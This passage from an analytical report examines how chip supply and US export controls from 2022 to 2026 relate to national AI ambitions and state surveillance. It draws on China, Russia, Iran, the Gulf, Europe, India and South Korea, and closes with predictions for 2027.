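|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, 5,448 Nvidia chips | A public network 20 times larger by 2030 | Research |
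| European Union | JUPITER, about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | Research now, frontier models later |
| India | About 38,000 chips in private data centres, at subsidised prices | About 20,000 more | Start-ups and Indian-language models |
| South Korea | About 13,000 chips bought with the 2025 budget | At least 50,000 for public use | National models and industry |

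The machines already running are too small to train frontier models. The chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER are about as fast as H100s, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of JUPITER for about 20 months, and climate scientists and physicists could not use it during that time. Twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would equal about 109,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in under five months. A gigafactory full of Blackwell chips could finish it in two months, but frontier models will be well beyond Grok 4 before one opens.

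Public machines also make up a small part of the computing power these countries host. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, estimates that the continent has about 5% of the world's AI computing power. It projects about two gigawatts there by the end of 2026 and 21 by 2031, if companies and governments build most of what they have announced. The forecast argues that a large share would make foreign governments more reluctant to cut Europe off from AI. The Gulf experience suggests that this depends on who owns the chips. A European government could tax or regulate an American company's data centre, but it would have trouble using it as leverage without losing the company's next investment.

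India subsidises access to AI chips instead of owning most of them. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, won the use of 4,096 H100s to train a model for Indian languages. In six months, those chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of the number used to train Grok 4. This is a reasonable way to get a model that understands Tamil or Marathi, since American laboratories have less reason to perfect their models in those languages.

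South Korea comes closest to a public attempt to build frontier models. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models, supplied some with chips, and asked for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including the internet company Naver. Naver had used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and officials ruled that its model was not independent enough. A government that only wanted good AI for its factories would not have cared where the weights came from. South Korea wants near-frontier models more to be independent of foreign suppliers than to beat a rival. It has far fewer chips than China or the United States, so abundance can't explain this aim, but a belief among leaders that a country needs its own models can. Still, matching 95% of the performance of today's leading models is a long way from seeking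 general AI.

All four also use AI in policing or security. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3 million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. Under the earlier assumptions, a single H100 could process all of those faces in under four minutes, so cancelling the British government's new supercomputers would not stop the scanning.

### States with few advanced chips

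Russia and Iran are better tests of scarcity, because sanctions stop both from buying the best chips openly. Russia's highest-ranked public supercomputer, owned by the technology company Yandex, has 1,592 A100s, which have about the same computing power as 500 H100s. Russia's total supply is certainly larger, since companies don't list everything and smugglers bring chips in, but nobody suggests it is close to China's.

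Moscow has nonetheless run one of the world's largest face-recognition systems since 2020. The city has more than 200,000 cameras, and checking one face a second from each would take about 13 H100s. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Police detained some of them in the metro before they could reach a protest. In July that year the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. The court also found that police had apparently used face recognition to find him.

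Iran relies on imported equipment and on people for surveillance. The United States blacklisted the Chinese camera maker Tiandy in December 2022, partly for supplying the Revolutionary Guards. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities had used drones and face recognition to find women without headscarves. They also described an app that let police and approved members of the public report the number plates of cars carrying these women. The app needs hardly any computing power because its users look for the women themselves.

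Neither case shows that a shortage of chips pushed these governments towards surveillance. Both had repressive police forces before AI was useful to them, and would probably buy the same tools if they had millions of chips. The shortage has kept Russia behind the frontier, but the country is still developing models. State-controlled Sberbank released a GigaChat model in November 2025 with 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. If Sberbank used as much training text as DeepSeek did for a similar model, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2,000 H100s could do in about six weeks.

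### The market for finished surveillance systems

The AI Global Surveillance Index, published in 2019, is the best-known count of surveillance buyers, but it is now mainly of historical interest. To compile it, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries for three kinds of system: "smart city" platforms, face recognition, and predictive or data-driven policing. At least 75 countries used one or more. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied 32.

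In the index, AI surveillance was more common in advanced democracies, about half of which used it, than in closed autocracies, where the figure was 37%. But the index recorded only whether a system was present, so a city with careful rules on face recognition counted the same as one that used it against protesters. Open countries also publish more about what their police buy, which probably inflated their share. Feldstein's last update, in 2022, added social media monitoring and found AI or big-data surveillance in at least 97 of 179 countries. The rise from 75 countries partly reflects this wider definition.

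Seventy-five countries had already bought these tools by the first count in 2019, when the H100 did not exist and few governments had any large AI cluster.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the four economists who studied Chinese police purchases, covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which buyers in 136 countries imported AI. China accounted for 250 of the deals and the United States for 215. In face recognition, China led by 201 deals to 128. To see whether China simply exports a lot of technology to everyone, the economists compared China's AI sales with American AI sales and with Chinese sales of other advanced products.

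Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The pattern did not appear in American AI exports or in China's other high-technology exports, so it isn't just a result of who trades with China. Like Chinese prefectures, these countries were especially likely to buy the technology in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to weaken around the same time.

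That last finding doesn't show that the imports caused the decline, since a government preparing to crack down might both buy cameras and weaken its courts. The economists counted deals but didn't measure their value or what police did with the equipment, and their data leave out secret sales. Even so, the results suggest that governments buy these systems more for domestic control than because of chip supply. The seller trains the software, so the buyer needs only cameras, a few servers and money. Uganda, one of the world's poorer countries, bought a camera network with face recognition from Huawei for $126 million.

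### Exceptions

A state can therefore buy surveillance without frontier computing power, but it needs that power to train a frontier model. Falcon comes closest to an exception, because the Emirates trained a strong model before it had many chips. But the institute rented the computing power it lacked, and Falcon was still behind OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier. Sberbank's model, trained on Russia's limited supply, was also well behind. A small supply of computing power, owned or rented, is enough to train a respectable model, but no government outside the United States and China is known to have produced one that leads the world.

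Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so people in Britain help build frontier models, using chips that belong to an American company. The British government gets expertise and tax revenue from this, but no right to decide what the company trains.

The exception in surveillance is using a language model to describe live video, which almost no government could do nationwide with chips it controls. G42's licensed chips could process about one frame every two and a half seconds from every camera in a country of 10 million people. There is no public evidence that the Emirates is doing this, and renting the same chips to OpenAI's customers would earn a lot of money. If Emirati police began such a programme after the chips arrived, it would be the first good example of a large chip supply making a new kind of surveillance possible.

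## What changed when chip supplies were cut or opened

The clearest way to test whether chip supply shapes a state's aims is to compare one country before and after its supply changes. Since October 2022 the United States has made five important changes to China's access to AI chips, four of them restrictions. If a shortage of chips pushes a state away from general AI, China should have moved effort towards surveillance and everyday uses after each cut, and back towards general AI when supply recovered.

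| Step | What Washington changed | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for fast chips with fast links, and for advanced chipmaking tools | H800s, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test, which caught the H800 | H20s, and chips rented abroad |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Stockpiles, rented and smuggled chips |
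| January 2026 | Agreed to consider H200 licences case by case | H200s, if Beijing allowed them in |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large rentals abroad | Stockpiles, small rentals and Chinese chips |

### The first four steps

An American rule of October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which for Nvidia's H100 is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. Nvidia kept the H100's speed, slowed its links to other chips and sold the result in China as the H800. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, so the largest buyers were not yet very short of them.

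A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test and added limits on a chip's computing power per unit of area. According to National Law Review (2023), the rule kept the China-wide licence requirements of 2022. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just below one of the new limits, 2,400. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's chips also need.

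In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The cut lasted about three months. In July Washington said it would grant the licences, but Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and urged Chinese firms to avoid the chip. Three months is too short for the cut to have a visible effect on a country's research priorities, and by then Beijing was also restricting the supply.

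The fourth step loosened the controls. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for H200 chips case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China to half the number sold for use in the United States.

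The first three steps slowed the growth in China's stock of chips and made chips more expensive, but none of them reduced the stock. Chinese companies kept finding new ways to get chips, and the official total still grew by 146% in the year to September 2026. The changes in control policy are therefore a weak experiment, because supply kept rising for most of the period.

### The remote-access rule

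The November 2026 rule was the first to threaten computing power that Chinese laboratories were already using to train their best models. The October 2023 controls barred sales of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China but did not clearly cover renting. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026).

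The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. The requirement applies when the total processing performance (TPP) rented to all such customers, by one data centre or a linked group, exceeds 12 million. That is equivalent to 758 Nvidia H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Five racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would also exceed the limit.

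For training, 758 H100s are very few. On the assumptions used earlier, they would need five months to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 and 52 years to train one the size of Grok 4. But they are a lot for control tools, enough to process all of China's text if a small model did the first pass, or to run the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 about 19 times over. The bureau lists cyber-espionage and disinformation among its reasons for the rule, but those uses can stay well below the threshold, so the rule can slow them only by making future Chinese models worse.

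Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, so the period ends on 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

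The rule has gaps. It exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, and it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. It may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, and had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress has not passed. The bureau now maintains that an older rule already required a licence wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

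The rule is the best natural experiment of the five cases. The US government issued it days after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips. Officials had debated such a rule for years, but its timing had little to do with what Chinese laboratories or the Chinese government were doing. That makes it easier to attribute later changes in China to the cut.

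### How Chinese laboratories responded

DeepSeek's case partly supports the common claim that export controls led to China's efficient models. Its V3 model, the basis for R1, was trained on 2,048 H800s for about two months. Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips to comply with the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek's technical report describes making up for this by setting aside part of each chip to manage data traffic. But every laboratory has a reason to save computing power, and DeepSeek used its savings to get closer to the frontier. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

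The controls explain less well why Chinese firms release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B, an open model with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022, two months before the first rule. Publishing a model suits a company with few chips, because customers run it on their own chips. But it also attracts engineers and wins users abroad, so Chinese firms might have done it without the controls.

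When the rules stopped them from buying chips, large Chinese companies moved their training to Southeast Asia. This counts against the idea that scarcity redirects effort, since the companies went to some trouble to keep training frontier models instead of settling for cheaper work at home. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* puts the share at about 30%, citing an analyst at Hutong Research.

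Moving to Chinese chips has been harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by the Chinese authorities, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the chips were unstable, the connections between them were slow, and the software was weaker than Nvidia's. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the model, and released the model later than planned. The account relies on unnamed sources, but the problems are plausible because a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, while a finished model can run on a few.

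DeepSeek is trying again to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, this time V5, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the next Qwen models are training on the company's own chips. If V5 turns out well, a lack of American chips will matter less than it has so far, though supply would still be a problem. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest ones, The Straits Times reports.

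### Delayed models

The new rule drew complaints within days. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China". Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Lau expected the company's next model to take longer to train. Wu said on 19 November that Alibaba might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance.

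These statements are forecasts, since nobody could have observed a delay in two days. Executives also have a reason to blame Washington for late products. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba gave better evidence. They told the Wall Street Journal that work on new models had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they were short of computing power. The slowdowns came before the rule, when renting was still possible, so the November cut made an existing shortage worse.

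Laboratories reveal their priorities in how they ration chips. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model, though a surge in demand could explain that without any change in its training. By contrast, after the H20 restriction of 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's best chips would go first to uses that earned money immediately, such as advertising, and only then to training.

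Tencent behaved as the scarcity explanation predicts and DeepSeek did the opposite, probably because their businesses differ. Tencent earns its money from games and advertising, while DeepSeek's main asset is its reputation for good models. A Morningstar analyst quoted in the Economist article thinks falling behind could threaten the survival of smaller laboratories, because they need new models to raise money. A shortage can therefore either weaken or strengthen a company's commitment to frontier training.

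The founder of Inspired AI, an education firm, says in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) that the rule has had minimal effect on companies that only use AI, because few train their own models and those that do need only modest chips. A small effect is to be expected in the first weeks, since the models these companies use already exist. They could still suffer later if everyday use keeps growing and laboratories take more of the domestic chips for training.

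### The H200s that Beijing kept out

In early November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Their combined computing power equals a third of what ChinaTalk counted inside the country. They could train six models the size of Grok 4 at the same time, each in about five months. Washington treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so the chips had presumably already cleared those controls and still needed Beijing's approval.

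Other reports, however, describe approved purchases. Sources told Reuters that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. The Information had reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but expected them to run their models on Chinese chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips.

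These reports are compatible if Beijing blocked bulk imports but allowed small quotas. Quotas of 10,000 chips for each of eight companies would total 80,000, which is under the reported ceiling. They would not account for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of those sales in other quarters or may still own the chips. It has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

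The simplest explanation is that Beijing cares more about self-reliance than about reaching the frontier quickly. If companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, few would struggle with Huawei's as DeepSeek did, and Chinese chipmakers would lose the customers they need to improve. Officials held to this policy even though companies plainly wanted the chips and were paying high prices for them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier.

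Beijing may also have held the chips back to gain leverage in trade talks, or because it feared they contained tracking devices. Or it may have expected Washington to reverse its policy again, as it had twice in four months over the H20, and wanted to avoid building an industry on a supply that could disappear.

A more serious objection is that Beijing may have given up little by refusing the H200. China's best laboratories were already training abroad on faster Blackwell chips. As long as they could do that, officials could protect Huawei's market at home without losing much at the frontier. The reported quotas fit this reading because they reserved foreign chips for training, the job that Chinese chips did worst.

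The H200 decision shows that Beijing was willing to accept some delay for the sake of its chip industry, not that it is indifferent to frontier models. If Beijing had only wanted AI in factories and hospitals, it would have had more reason to let the H200s run existing models, which they do very well, than to keep them for training new ones.

Under the remote-access rule, refusing chips now sets laboratories back more. If officials release the chips in Hong Kong over the coming months, they probably refused them earlier because laboratories could train elsewhere. If the chips stay in storage while Tencent and others delay their models, there will be a much stronger case that officials put self-reliance first.

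### Surveillance and cyber operations

No good public data series on Chinese surveillance or state hacking covers all five steps. The best data on police purchases of face recognition end in 2019, three years before the first step.

The annual reports of Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, are a rough substitute. They give the revenue of the division that sells to police, traffic authorities and other public bodies in China.

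| Year | Revenue from Chinese public bodies (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.2 |
| 2022 | 16.1 |
| 2023 | 15.4 |
| 2024 | 13.5 |

Revenue fell by 30% in the three years in which Washington introduced its first two cuts to chip supplies. One would expect revenue to rise if a shortage of advanced chips pushed China towards surveillance. The cuts probably did not cause the fall, since most of 2022 had passed before the first rule and local governments were short of money. The figures also cover only one company, which Washington had blacklisted in 2019, and cameras are only part of surveillance, so police could have spent less on them and more on software.

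Police bureaus began announcing their use of DeepSeek in February 2025, two months before the H20 restriction, so that cut did not prompt it.

Hacking by groups linked to China rose 150% in 2024, the first full year after the October 2023 rule, according to the security company CrowdStrike. But CrowdStrike counts what its own products detect, and most of that activity did not depend on AI. The campaign Anthropic found in September 2025 came five months after the H20 restriction, but it was probably not a response to chip supply, because China had ample chips for it. Chip controls may still have contributed indirectly, since a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to steal it. The published cases are not enough to tell how often that happened.

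There is even less evidence about the January 2026 opening. Few H200s arrived, so a lack of change in surveillance or hacking would mean little, and it is too early to see any effect of the November rule.

### Did scarcity create China's applied focus?

China was concentrating on applied AI long before Washington restricted its access to chips. Police purchases of face recognition grew from 2013. In December 2017, a few months after the national AI plan, the industry ministry set goals for 2020 in products such as medical imaging, translation and home devices. One goal was for face recognition to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex, moving scenes. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, so scarcity can't be the original cause of the focus on applied AI.

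Chinese laboratories also trained on a modest scale before the controls, when they had a choice. GLM-130B was trained in the spring and summer of 2022 on 768 A100s, which together have less than a third of the TPP that the remote-access rule now allows without a licence. Google's PaLM, announced that April, took about eight times as much computing power to train. The gap probably arose because Chinese investors and companies were less willing to bet on very large models. One exception was Wu Dao 2.0, which the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in 2021 and which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3.

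The scarcity explanation also fits poorly with what happened after the first cut. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and by April 2023 China's Politburo was calling for the development of general AI. Official interest rose just as chip supply became less secure. The rivalry explanation predicts that kind of reaction to a competitor's advance.

Scarcity may still have strengthened a preference China already had for adopting AI widely. The timing fits, since the government first promoted "AI Plus" in March 2024, five months after the second cut, and issued its detailed plan in August 2025, four months after the H20 restriction. But language models became good enough to use in offices and factories over the same period, and the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promoted adoption, although the United States had no shortage of chips. China also hasn't cut back on everyday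 use of AI, which needs a great many chips and has kept growing quickly.

The controls appear to have limited the quality of Chinese models and slowed their release. The engineers' accounts, the failed Huawei run and the price of H200 servers all support this. The evidence that the controls changed what China wants is much weaker.

### What 2027 could show

As an experiment, the changes in China's chip supply have problems that more data won't fix. They involve one country, and no comparable country kept its chips. Washington tightened the rules partly because Chinese AI was improving, so the cuts were not independent of the progress. Companies saw some cuts coming and stockpiled chips. Beijing also changed the supply itself when it blocked the H200. American laboratories are making their models harder to copy at the same time as Chinese laboratories are losing access to chips.

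Any study of the rule's effects will first need to check whether supply falls in 2027. The bureau could grant most of the licences, a court could suspend the rule, or Chinese companies could rent computing power through firms in Europe or the United States with no obvious ties to China. If Chinese firms still reach the 2.8 million H100e abroad that the Institute for Progress projected for the end of 2027, supply will not have been cut.

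If supply does fall, the five explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What China should do in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Abundance | Give up more general-AI work as each remaining chip becomes more valuable elsewhere, with little official effort to save it |
| Scarcity | Move chips from frontier training to cheaper uses against its leaders' wishes, and move them back if licences or the Hong Kong chips restore supply |
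| Rivalry | Protect its best laboratories, especially if the American lead grows, and ease off only if American laboratories slow down |
| Domestic control | Keep buying surveillance tools in line with unrest and local budgets, with no change around the February deadline |
| Belief | Reserve chips for general AI if its leaders have come to believe in it, or leave the laboratories to cope if they have not |

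Rivalry and belief both predict that Beijing will protect the laboratories if its leaders are convinced, so a cluster set aside for DeepSeek would not show which explanation is right. A slowdown by American laboratories, which some of their leaders proposed in September, might. If Beijing carried on at full speed anyway, fear of losing a race would no longer be a good explanation.

The rule may also provide a test of the abundance explanation outside China. If Chinese tenants leave, data centres in Malaysia could have hundreds of thousands of spare advanced chips, acquired for reasons unrelated to Malaysian policy. If the abundance explanation is right, a government with that many idle chips in the country should become more interested in building its own advanced models. The owners are more likely to look for American customers, as Gulf companies have done.

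Timing will make the rule's effects harder to judge. Miller, a historian of the chip industry, notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the trade truce between Washington and Beijing expires in January with no extension agreed. A new dispute over tariffs or rare earths could therefore change Beijing's behaviour around the same time as the licence deadline. China's annual work report in March will give an early sign of whether its official aims have changed. Any delay to new models caused by the rule may not be visible until late 2027, because many models released in the first half of that year will have been trained on chips that companies rented before the deadline.
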